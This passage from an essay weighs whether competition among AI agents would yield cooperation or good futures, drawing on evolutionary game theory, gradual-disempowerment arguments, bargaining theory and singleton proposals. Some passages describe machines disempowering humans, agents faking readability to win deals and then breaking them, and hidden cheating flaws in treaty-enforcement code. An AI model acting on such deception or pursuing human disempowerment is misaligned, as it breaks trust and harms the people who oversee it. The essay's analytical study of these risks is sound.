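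A small game illustrates the condition on memory. Each time two agents meet, each can help the other. The helper loses 1 point and the other gains 3, so two agents who always help each other gain 2 points each per meeting. An agent that takes help without giving any gains 3 points the first time, but nothing afterwards if its partner then refuses to help. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the two will meet again. Helping is worth an expected total of 2/(1 − w) points and cheating is worth 3, so helping is better if w is more than one third. Helping is worth 20 points if w is 0.9 but only 2.5 if w is 0.2, in which case a selfish agent cheats.

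AIs might meet several of these conditions better than we do. They could have longer memories and longer futures together, and they might read each other's thoughts, which would make lying hard. Millidge therefore thinks they could be far more cooperative than humans. But under the conditions in his table, the better agents become at cooperating, the less they need the feelings and rules that get humans to cooperate. The selfish agent in the game helps whenever w is above one third, whether or not it likes anyone.

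### Agents that can copy themselves

When the talk appeared on LessWrong, one commenter argued that copying would undo much of it. An AI that acquires more chips can use them to run more copies of itself, which then acquire more chips. Because the copies already share the same goals, they don't need friendship to hold them together or anger to keep them honest.

Copying could also end the rough equality of power. Suppose that one of ten equal agents doubles its numbers every month while the others don't. After three months it has a strength of 8 against their combined 9, and after four months it has 16. The others could keep up by copying too, but then the world might contain a handful of families of copies instead of trillions of separate agents. Millidge's conditions could still hold between the families, which would have reason to trade and keep their word. But nearly all minds would belong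 to these families, and the conditions would no longer explain cooperation within them.

Merging, which Millidge himself discussed, has a similar effect. He compared it to the point in evolution when single cells joined to form animals. Empires have stayed small because a ruler must send a general to conquer distant land, and the general may decide to take power himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, which might allow much larger minds to form. These minds would need a defence against parts that reproduce for their own benefit, as a body needs one against cancer. Millidge hopes that such a mind would have broadly appealing values, because agents wouldn't join it otherwise.

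A commenter pointed out that agents might join on much narrower terms. If one mind wants paperclips and another, with 1 per cent of the bargaining power, wants staples, they could merge into a mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, and both might gain. In the accounting model, this merger could raise u by ending the waste of rivalry, but it would not change s. Millidge's comparison with the body also suggests that cooperation doesn't require attachment, since liver cells cooperate more closely than any group of friends and nobody thinks they are fond of one another.

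The commenter who described copying also distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. Habits kept only for their usefulness are easy to drop. A child learns to ask their parents for lifts, then grows up and stops asking. Someone who has walked the same way for decades changes their walk at once when they put on high heels. An agent that cooperates out of such a habit will stop when cooperating no longer helps, perhaps a little later than an agent that recalculates every time. The commenter didn't think either agent was capable of real friendship.

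This objection is persuasive against the rules in Millidge's account, since he expects agents to follow rules only because calculation uses a lot of resources. It is less persuasive against the drives, since evolution made animals want the objects of those drives for their own sake. But evolution did this to creatures that couldn't reason about strategy, as Christiano argued about the drive to expand. An agent that can reason can see the advantage of having allies without being fond of them. And even if selection did build drives into AIs, it could produce many different designs. Another commenter imagined tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

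Another commenter asked who would benefit. Competition may have produced kindness among humans of similar power, but humans have not been kind to most other animals. A society of machines might have trust, coalitions and even a sort of affection that did not extend to us, or to any being able to enjoy them. The commenter said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be lifeless.

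A defender of the talk conceded that competition doesn't always produce goodness, but argued that it can, and that it did in human evolution. The defender added that cooperation may be a common result, even if it leaves humans out and doesn't lead to values we'd call good. These claims seem right, but they are much weaker than the claim that competition alone would capture most of the value of the future.

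### Partly moral preferences

All this leaves open whether competition can favour agents who want to do right, as well as agents who find it useful. Economists have a model in which it does. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would last in a population where people rationally choose what they prefer and those with higher payoffs leave more successors. They placed almost no restrictions on what people could want. The preferences that stood out combine selfishness with a kind of morality:

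utility = (1 − k)·(own payoff) + k·(own payoff if everyone acted likewise)

A person with a k of 0 is purely selfish, while a person with a k of 1 does whatever would work out best if everybody did it, an idea Alger and Weibull take from Immanuel Kant. Most people would fall in between.

The value of k that selection favours depends on how often people meet others of their own type. It is the value that the chance of an honest person's partner being honest, minus the chance of a dishonest person's partner being honest, approaches as one of the two types becomes very rare. If these chances approach 60 per cent and 20 per cent, k is 0.4. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself.

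This is the right amount of morality because a rare newcomer with different preferences can't beat a settled population that has it. A fraction k of the newcomer's partners share its preferences and act as it does, and the rest act like the residents, so its average payoff is the mixture in the formula. The residents already choose what makes that mixture largest, so the newcomer can't earn more by acting differently.

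In the game where a helper loses 1 and the other person gains 3, a purely selfish person who will never meet the partner again doesn't help. For the partly moral person, helping lowers the first term by 1 − k, because the helper loses 1 whatever the partner does. It raises the second term by 2k, because everyone would gain 2 if everyone helped. The person therefore helps when 2k is more than 1 − k, which happens when k is more than one third.

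Suppose a few helpers live among people who never help. If k is 0.5, a helper meets another helper half the time. The helper gains 2 in those meetings and loses 1 in the others, for an average of 0.5, while nearly everyone else averages about 0. If k is 0.2, a helper averages −0.4, and helpers soon die out.

The threshold for w in the repeated game was also one third, but the selfish agent there helps because its partner may be able to repay or punish it later, while the partly moral agent helps a stranger it will never see again, without expecting anything in return. Unlike Millidge's conditions, the model gives the optimist a reason for competition to favour decency that doesn't depend on being watched.

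This kind of decency differs from concern for others, though. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or catch a stag worth 4 to each of them if both try, and everyone currently hunts hares. A hunter who cares about the other's success has no reason to try for the stag, because the other would still catch one hare and the first would go hungry. A partly moral hunter, who gives weight k to what would happen if everybody did the same, tries for the stag if 4k is more than 1. This could move a whole population from hares to stags, but a partner who keeps hunting hares is no better off.

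Alger and Weibull think that k is usually above zero, since people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their religion or values. They also argue that partly moral people would give money to strangers and contribute to public goods, as many subjects do in laboratory experiments. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) objects that if payoffs are sums of money, such preferences can't explain several other patterns in the experiments.

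### What the model leaves out

The theorem applies to a very large population whose members meet in pairs, with both people in a pair facing the same choices and payoffs. The rate at which people meet others of their own type is set outside the model. People know how common each type is but can't see their partner's preferences. The theorem shows that partly moral preferences can persist against rare newcomers once nearly everyone has them, but it doesn't explain how those preferences become common.

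A "payoff" in this model is evolutionary success, so the partly moral agent wants everyone together to have more successors. Such agents might share a galaxy fairly, waste very little of it, and fill it with more agents like themselves. This kind of morality would raise u, but it would raise s only if having successors happened to require lives worth living.

A machine that deals mostly with its own copies has a k close to 1, so selection would favour almost complete cooperation within that family of copies. The machine might deal with other families too rarely to affect k much, or its encounters with them might be unrelated to their preferences. Humans would be outside every family, and the game gives no weight to anyone who isn't a player. Selection could therefore produce agents that cooperate almost completely with their own family and are indifferent to everyone else.

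The assumption that preferences are hidden may also fail if AIs can read each other's code. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger 2023) gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake, and each person's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. Two people who care only about their own scores put in 4 units of effort each and score 16 each. Then one selfish person is paired with a spiteful person, whose preferences subtract half of the other's score. The selfish person can see this, expects heavy fishing and cuts back to about 3.87 units. The spiteful person puts in 4.52 and scores 16.02, slightly more than each person in the selfish pair, so spite begins to spread.

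Spite doesn't take over, at least with these numbers. Two spiteful people overfish and score only 14.8 each, while a selfish person paired with a spiteful one scores 15.0. The two types do equally well when about 13 per cent of people are spiteful.

Now suppose each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as it might in joint research. If we reverse the sign of that effect in Alger's equation and keep the other numbers, two selfish people score 44.44 each. A visibly kind person, who values the partner's score half as much as their own, gets 44.47 with a selfish partner because the partner responds by working harder. Two kind people score 48 each, while a selfish person with a kind partner scores 47.6. Kind people therefore score higher than selfish ones however common kindness is, so kindness spreads to everyone.

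When agents can inspect each other's minds, visible kindness is an advantage if they build things together, but visible spite can help an agent when they are dividing something fixed. A race for unclaimed galaxies is more like dividing something fixed, as in the lake example.

Agents might also choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models this choice instead of imposing matches from outside the model. It finds that "parochial efficient" types, which seek out their own kind and play efficiently with them, prevail even when preferences are hidden. If partner choice is common, we should expect very good cooperation inside groups, which supports the optimist's claim about cooperation, but the result gives little reason to expect that outsiders will be treated well.

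In the accounting model, suppose that cooperation ends most wasteful rivalry, raising u from 0.5 to 0.95, and that agents with valuable goals hold 5 per cent of what remains. If the by-products are worth nothing, the value of the future nearly doubles, from 0.025 to 0.0475, but it still falls far short of half unless the cooperators' own goals are good.

### When institutions stop needing people

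People today depend on companies and governments that have no affection for them but often serve them quite well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is largely because these institutions need people. If this is right, AI offers a test of whether cooperation built on mutual need survives when institutions no longer need the people who depend on them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep large systems serving their interests. They can act openly, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because the systems depend on human work and thought. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason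 to pay for schools and extend rights. Even autocracies have needed educated workers, and in South Korea and Taiwan investment in education helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

If machines do this work better, Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentives to weaken even if no AI plots against anyone. A company that insists on human oversight loses to one that hands its decisions to machines. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little to gain from listening to its citizens. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect themselves through the state. Even the expectation of automation may speed up this process, because people don't want to spend years training for a job that a machine will soon take.

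This argument has the same structure as the helping game, with a ruler in place of the selfish agent. Suppose a ruler who cares only about revenue spends 1 unit on each citizen's schooling and gets 3 back in taxes and work, so the ruler keeps the schools open. If machines reduce the return to 0.1, the ruler closes the schools, even though the ruler's goal is the same. A ruler who valued the citizens for their own sake might keep the schools open, but that motive wouldn't have come from competition.

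Kulveit and colleagues see a similar safeguard in culture. Ideologies have needed people to spread and maintain them, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost to others. An ideology that AIs could spread and maintain would not have this limit. This difference is probably real, but the history of farming suggests that the old safeguard was weak. Farming may have harmed farmers' health, yet it spread because farming communities outcompeted others. The safeguard protected a community's strength, which is only loosely related to how well its members live.

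Mutual need is also weaker protection than it seems. Plantation owners needed their slaves, and farmers need their chickens, but that need hasn't ensured good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues themselves fear that humans might end up like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can't understand or influence. A worker is better off than a slave because the worker can leave or refuse, so the employer has to offer something. Institutions have served people best when they needed people's consent as well as their labour. AI threatens both needs, because people whose work is no longer necessary can't put pressure on an employer by striking.

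People could still grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing and most activity serves ends that have little to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more means of expression than ever but little influence over the states around them. Such a future might still be excellent on a bounded view, but on a linear view its value would depend almost entirely on the machines' goals and whether they had experiences. In the harsher case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until even food becomes unaffordable.

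The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would not let this happen quietly. In his view, accounts like this one include feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they believe is coming, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. In the same way, the expectation of powerful AI could set off movements, counter-movements and serious conflict long before machines could replace everyone. He claims only that these conflicts would open up more possible futures than a smooth decline, not that they would end well.

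This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and answer that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. The two sides mostly disagree about timing. A general strike is a powerful threat while people do most of the work, but not once they do hardly any, so people have far more leverage if they act on a forecast than if they wait for proof. But a country that protected its citizens by keeping machines out of certain jobs would risk falling behind one that didn't, and would then have to persuade its rival to accept the same limits.

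## Whether agents would bargain, defend or govern their way out

When a country wants its rival to accept limits in a negative-sum race, it helps that the rival is losing too. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may both expect to do better from a compromise than from fighting until one of them has everything. Neither side needs to be kind, since even a paperclip maximiser has a reason to avoid a war that it expects to waste iron it could use.

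### Why rational rivals still fight

Suppose two powers dispute 100 star systems. Both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that the fighting would destroy 20 of the systems. War would leave the first power with 48 systems on average and the second with 32, so both do better if they split the systems 60 to 40. If they can't divide the prize, as with a throne, they could hold a lottery with the same odds.

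Assadi takes two explanations of why the powers might fight anyway from the political scientist James Fearon. One is private information. Suppose the first power has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to nine in ten. It now expects 72 systems from a war and won't settle for less. Its rival still expects 32 from fighting, so it will give up at most 68, and no split satisfies both. The first power could reveal the weapon, but then the rival might find a defence against it. Claiming to have a weapon wouldn't convince the rival, because a power without one would make the same claim. Similarly, proving that the United States could retaliate after a nuclear attack might help an enemy prevent the retaliation.

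The other explanation is that neither side can commit itself to keeping an agreement. Suppose there is no secret weapon and the powers agree on 60 and 40. The first power uses its 60 systems to build a larger fleet, which raises its chance of winning a second war to eight in ten. The rival could expect only 16 systems from that war, so the first power can demand another 20 and expect to get them. A rival that foresees this will fight at once, because it can expect 32 systems from a war now and only 20 from the peace. Both would gain if the first power could be held to a promise to make no further demands, but no court can enforce one.

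Powers also fight because they miscalculate. Assadi suggests that the German, Russian and Austrian leaders expected a limited war in 1914 and might have held back if they had foreseen a total one. AI advisers could make such errors rarer, but they would not remove Fearon's two obstacles, which can stop even perfectly rational agents from agreeing.

### Proofs, deposits and robot enforcers

Assadi considers several technologies that might help. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so a country might use one to show that its missiles would survive an attack without showing where they are. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders prove that they were prepared to fight. But today's lie detectors are not very reliable, and Assadi warns that future technology might help deceivers more than it helps honest negotiators.

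Deposits could help prevent broken promises. Jon Hovi and colleagues propose that countries signing a climate treaty each place a large sum in escrow, which they lose if they break the treaty. If the first power could gain 20 star systems by making new demands, a deposit worth 30 would remove the temptation. Assadi points to cryptographic services that can hold deposits without a trusted bank, though at present they mostly serve criminals. The method works best when the gain from cheating is modest. No deposit would deter a power that could conquer everything by cheating, because it could take back the deposit along with everything else.

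Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement whatever their makers later want. But each maker has a reason to hide a flaw in the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how well such flaws can be hidden. Entrants wrote software for two imaginary countries that had agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons and needed to confirm that an object was a real warhead. The code had to let one side cheat without looking suspicious to expert judges. The winning program secretly changed how much data it compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for destroying weapons that it still had.

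Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid these problems by showing one another their source code and rewriting themselves to keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if these AIs resemble today's machine learning systems, their code may be about as hard to read as a brain. The best reason for optimism about bargaining is probably that AIs might redesign themselves to be more readable, since an agent that others can trust will get better deals. But an agent that only looked readable would get the same deals and could then break them.

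### Three ways out and a lower bound

Assadi describes three conditions under which competition might not decide the future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. The historical evidence on whether one will form is mixed. The largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to empires and superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help from countries that break the rules but cannot use force against them. A world government could also form through conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and a country that began a similar rise at 15 per cent might end up with nearly all of it. But even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled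 for only a small part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

The second condition is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers enforce limits on themselves. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing without help from the state by limiting the number of licences, dividing the water into numbered places and drawing lots for them. Each boat moved along one place a day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Countries also limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Rivals in space would find cheating much harder to detect than the fishers did, because they might learn of a breach only centuries later.

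The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which makes agreement unnecessary. A group that can easily defend what it has can live as it likes and ignore more competitive neighbours. The people of the Andaman Islands could go on hunting and gathering for thousands of years partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

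However, defence protects bad neighbours as well as good ones. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if one star system fell under a regime that caused enormous suffering, nobody outside could fight a just war to end it. Another worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, defending territory would not protect anyone in its path.

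Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He recommends no particular figures, but if the three probabilities were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the bound would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The later probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions are related. For example, if no world government forms because every country is too well defended to conquer, a defensive advantage is more likely.

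The figure of 0.15 is a lower bound because there are other routes to an evolutionary future. A world government might collapse, or might never try to control competition. Under the figures above, the probability that a world government forms is 0.4. If a quarter of these governments did either, that would add 0.1, bringing the total to at least 0.25. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the bound of 0.15 falls to 0.12.

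The bound also assumes that competition always prevails when all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could stop it, but that doesn't prove nothing could. Competition might be weak, or it might happen to push the world somewhere people would have chosen anyway, which would not count as an evolutionary future by his definition. If there were a 30 per cent chance of an outcome like these, the product would be 0.105.

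Assadi's main point survives this adjustment. To get the bound below 1 per cent, someone who is equally confident at each step has to be about 80 per cent sure of each condition in turn, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.008. Being almost certain of one condition would also be enough. But the bound concerns only who or what chooses the future, and an evolutionary future could still be good.

### Trade between different aims

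A truce keeps agents from wasting resources, and trade can also move resources to the agents who have most use for them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider futures in which only some people come to care about what is really good, and ask how much those people could achieve by making deals with everyone else. They think this is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future.

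Suppose Ada wants an ideal society in the Milky Way and doesn't care about anywhere else. Ben wants as many happy lives as possible, so every galaxy is worth the same to him. Each starts with half of every galaxy we could reach, and so has half of what they want. Ada then gives Ben her half of the distant galaxies in return for his half of the Milky Way. She now has everything she wanted, and Ben is missing only one galaxy in 20 billion.

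If happy lives are what matters and value is linear in resources, this trade raises s from about a half to nearly 1 without changing anyone's aims. If competition has left 90 per cent of resources, V rises from 0.45 to about 0.9. But a paperclip maximiser could have made Ada the same offer, and she would have been just as pleased with it. Trade gives distant resources to whoever wants more of them, whether or not they will do anything good with them.

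Many people have some of Ada's wants and some of Ben's. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such a person's satisfaction as U = f(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself, y is what she spends on a cause, and f is a curve that flattens out. If f(x) is the natural logarithm of x, another unit spent on herself is worth 1/x, while another unit spent on the cause is always worth 1. She will therefore spend one unit on herself and the rest on the cause, whether she has ten units or ten billion.

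This doesn't necessarily mean that very rich people will become very generous, because the thing they want without limit need not be a good cause. They might want more galaxies for a collection, more shrines to themselves or more blissful copies of themselves. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't greatly raise the share that people spend on others.

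### When nobody has anything to give up

Two sides gain much less from trade when both want everything. If Ben's trading partner is a paperclip maximiser with half the galaxies, each of them wants every galaxy the other has. They can swap galaxies so that each gets ones better suited to their purposes, but neither can give up much without losing what they care about.

Two groups with different values would gain more from sharing resources than from splitting them if the same resources could serve both aims well. Suppose one group values only bliss and the other only wisdom. If they built a shared society that achieved 90 per cent of each group's ideal, each would get 90 per cent of what it wanted, rather than the 50 per cent it would get from using half the resources alone. But if the best compromise achieved only 30 per cent of each ideal, they would do better to split the resources. Moorhouse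 and MacAskill expect this to be the usual result among groups with unlimited wants, because the best use of matter on one view is probably very specific and nearly worthless on another. Similar groups may even find it harder to trade than dissimilar ones. For example, two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

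Much therefore depends on how many of the agents with unlimited wants have good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as among people in general. If 0.1 per cent of all people are altruists, then so are about 1 per cent of those who would compete for the distant galaxies. Trade with people like Ada might then multiply the altruists' share by ten and still leave them, on a linear view, 99 per cent short of the best possible future.

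The timing of a bargain also matters. People who still want a longer life and a comfortable home can get most of what they want with few resources, so they might agree now to give up distant galaxies. Once they have those comforts, their remaining wants may be unlimited and much harder to satisfy.

Locusts make bargaining harder because they want consumption itself. In the dispute over 100 star systems, suppose the weaker side consists of Locusts that are happy for anyone to burn anything. They expect to win 32 systems from a war, as before, but they also value the 20 systems destroyed in the fighting. War is therefore worth 52 systems to them and 48 to the other side. These add up to 100, so peace would leave no surplus for the two sides to share, even with perfect information and unbreakable promises.

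### When threats pay

Better ways of making promises also make it easier to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could bind herself to mistreat a huge number of animals unless Bob gives her half his galaxies. If he gives them up, he has fewer galaxies to use well, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed, which is not true of someone making an ordinary trade.

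Even a few threats that agents carry out could ruin a future. Suppose they use up 1 per cent of all resources and everything else goes perfectly. If bad things count as much as good things, the value is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the value is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, and extinction would have been better. In the accounting model, this loss is a negative d, even though u and s are both high.

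Threats that nobody carries out can also do harm, by moving resources to the agents most willing to make them. Forethought's essay suggests that people with the right values are less likely to threaten others, so s would fall. Laws against blackmail might help, but present laws ban only some ways of profiting from a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree on what to ban, and agents who expected to gain from threats would have reason to reject a strict law.

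These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He once put it at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The possibility of agreement and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. That is far below one half, but it is an average over very different possible futures, so it doesn't rule out a mostly great one.

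### The case for a singleton

Bostrom argued in 2004 that if competition leads by default to mindless outsourcers or joyless drudges, only a singleton could prevent that outcome. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

He first considered stopping such agents from arising. Error correction would not be enough, because agents also change as they learn, gain new abilities and combine with others. Preventing all unwelcome changes might require a ban on experiment and growth, and he thought such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

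He preferred to change incentives by having a government tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies. He favoured a tax over a ban because, under a tax, agents would still outsource the tasks where outsourcing helped most. Mindless machines could continue to operate if they enlarged the economy without threatening anyone.

A made-up example shows why a single country could not do this for long. Suppose mindless firms grow at 10 per cent a year and firms run by conscious minds grow at 8 per cent. A country where each kind owns half of everything could tax the first and subsidise the second so that both grew at 9 per cent and kept equal shares. A neighbour with only mindless firms would still grow at 10 per cent. If the two countries started equal, the neighbour would be about two and a half times as large after a century and 96 times as large after five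 centuries, so selection would now act between countries instead of between firms. The first country might foresee this and abandon its policy long before the gap grew that large. A singleton could keep the policy because it would have no neighbours.

Bostrom considered whether agents who value a good life could sustain it with their own resources. He gave three reasons for doubt. More efficient rivals might steal from them, either openly or by influencing the law, and would also reach unclaimed territory first. The agents' own values might change over time. And each agent would prefer that others contribute. Suppose a million agents would each gain 3 units from knowing that conscious life will continue, and ensuring that it does requires 1 unit from each of them. They would all gain if they all contributed. But a single contribution might improve the chance of success by only one in a million,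 so each contributor would give up 1 unit for an expected gain of 3 millionths of a unit.

These agents might also survive a war. Bostrom pointed out that the sides would probably not divide neatly between those who value a good life and those who don't. Shifting coalitions would look for allies, and if minds could bind themselves permanently, some agents with good aims might join the winning side in return for guaranteed safety. This is more hopeful than most models of competition allow. But the winning coalition would be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom thought it would be better to create one without the war.

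A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance of powers or a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. To keep control across space, it could give every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could also delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably, which only a power without rivals can safely do.

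### What a singleton could get wrong

Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that totalitarian rule would be more stable if it covered the whole world. People would have no example of a better life elsewhere, and the rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because a ruler who avoids all change doesn't have to work out which changes are dangerous. Hanson worries that a world government might decay even if nobody intended it. Organisms, legal systems, software and companies all tend to get worse with age, and at present younger competitors can replace them.

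Well-meaning rulers could also entrench a mistake. Assadi suggests that advanced AI might let a civilisation preserve its values indefinitely, but the same AI would also preserve a founder's prejudices.

How much this matters depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose there are ten groups and one of them has good aims. If they share the universe equally and competition wastes half of it, the good group has 5 per cent of all resources to use. If instead one group chosen at random becomes a singleton and nothing is wasted, there is a 10 per cent chance that the good group gets everything. On a linear view, the singleton has the higher expected value, 0.1 against 0.05. On a bounded view that counts goods but not bads, 5 per cent of the universe is enough for a nearly perfect future, so sharing makes such a future nearly certain, while a singleton has only a 10 per cent chance of producing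 one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with some readers of early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise*, who thought that even a global dictator would probably find out what is good and pursue it. They argue that people seldom act as though they are ignorant about morality and keen to learn. They also think concentrated power makes a good outcome from trade less likely, because a small ruling group may include nobody with the right values. Democracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because a majority might ban something that a minority rightly values very highly, even if the majority hardly cares about it.

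### How Carlsmith weighs control against competition

Because Locusts would refuse any truce, Carlsmith accepts that the usual answer is to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful. That might mean forbidding anyone to create them, or limiting reproduction, new technology, weapons or the settlement of space. He finds these measures frightening. He compares a government that used them to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him.

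Carlsmith is also unsure that anyone could make such measures work. A government would have to foresee which agents would become dangerous and prevent conflict within its own ranks. Selection acts on many things, including ideas and institutions, and nobody could stop all of it. There is no clear line to enforce either, because agents can move towards Locust-like values in small steps. An audience member proposed allowing every set of values except those of Locusts. Carlsmith replied that a narrow ban would help if Locusts were the only serious problem, but that good aims might have other competitive handicaps.

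He insists on comparing competition with the control people would actually get, which may be much worse than the kind they hoped for. The result can easily change with the odds of each outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that unrestrained competition would be worth 0.1, while control would be worth 0.6 if it went well, 0.05 if it led to stagnation and −0.5 if it led to tyranny. If the chances of those three outcomes are 40, 40 and 20 per cent, control has an expected value of 0.16 and is better than competition. If they are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, its expected value is only 0.05, and competition is better.

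The value of the competitive world is just as uncertain. Carlsmith warns against assuming that Locusts would be mindless slime, since they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep getting more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a Locust civilisation would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem, and people who think nature is good on the whole may think the same of such a civilisation. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, so we should not simply let it happen.

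Overall, he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from Locust-like values, despite the danger of too much control. When a questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that his view was not far from that. He said the right mixture of freedom and control may be a dull answer, but the truth is sometimes dull. His position seems reasonable, but enforcing even a narrow ban would take broad power, because a government that could stop anyone anywhere from building a Locust could probably stop them from building almost anything.

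### What agents would do without caring about the good

Agents can want truces, inspections, deposits or strong defences without caring about value. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would seek all of these because they can raise u. But in a world where one unconscious agent makes paperclips and another makes staples, even perfect peace and a thriving market would only produce more paperclips and staples. Carlsmith makes the similar point that markets satisfy the wants of whoever can pay.

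Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people might reach a mostly great future without aiming at it. They allow that this could happen, since wings evolved several times without anyone aiming for them. Sailors who care only about their wages can get a ship to the right island because somebody pays them to go there. If nobody aims at the good, something else has to connect what people want with what is good.

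People who seek good lives for themselves might also make the future good, just as trade made the world far richer although few people were trying to enrich it. This would work best if total welfare is what matters and people can recognize the value of good experiences by having them. Even then, people might not create many more happy lives if they gained nothing from doing so, and they might create digital servants who are useful to them but miserable. The best experiences might also be possible only for minds so different from ours that nobody could have them and remain the same person.

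Knowledge and great feats of engineering are another candidate, because nearly every agent has some use for them. But agents who want them only as a means to other ends, like the paperclip maximiser with its laboratories, will produce less of them than agents who want them for their own sake.

A small amount of concern can achieve a great deal if agents can trade. Suppose the owners of 99 per cent of all resources use digital workers who suffer, and could prevent the suffering by giving up a thousandth of what they own. The owners don't care about the workers, but a minority with the other 1 per cent does. The minority could pay the owners twice what the change would cost them and still keep about four-fifths of its own resources. Without the minority, nobody would pay to prevent the suffering, even though the cost would be the same.
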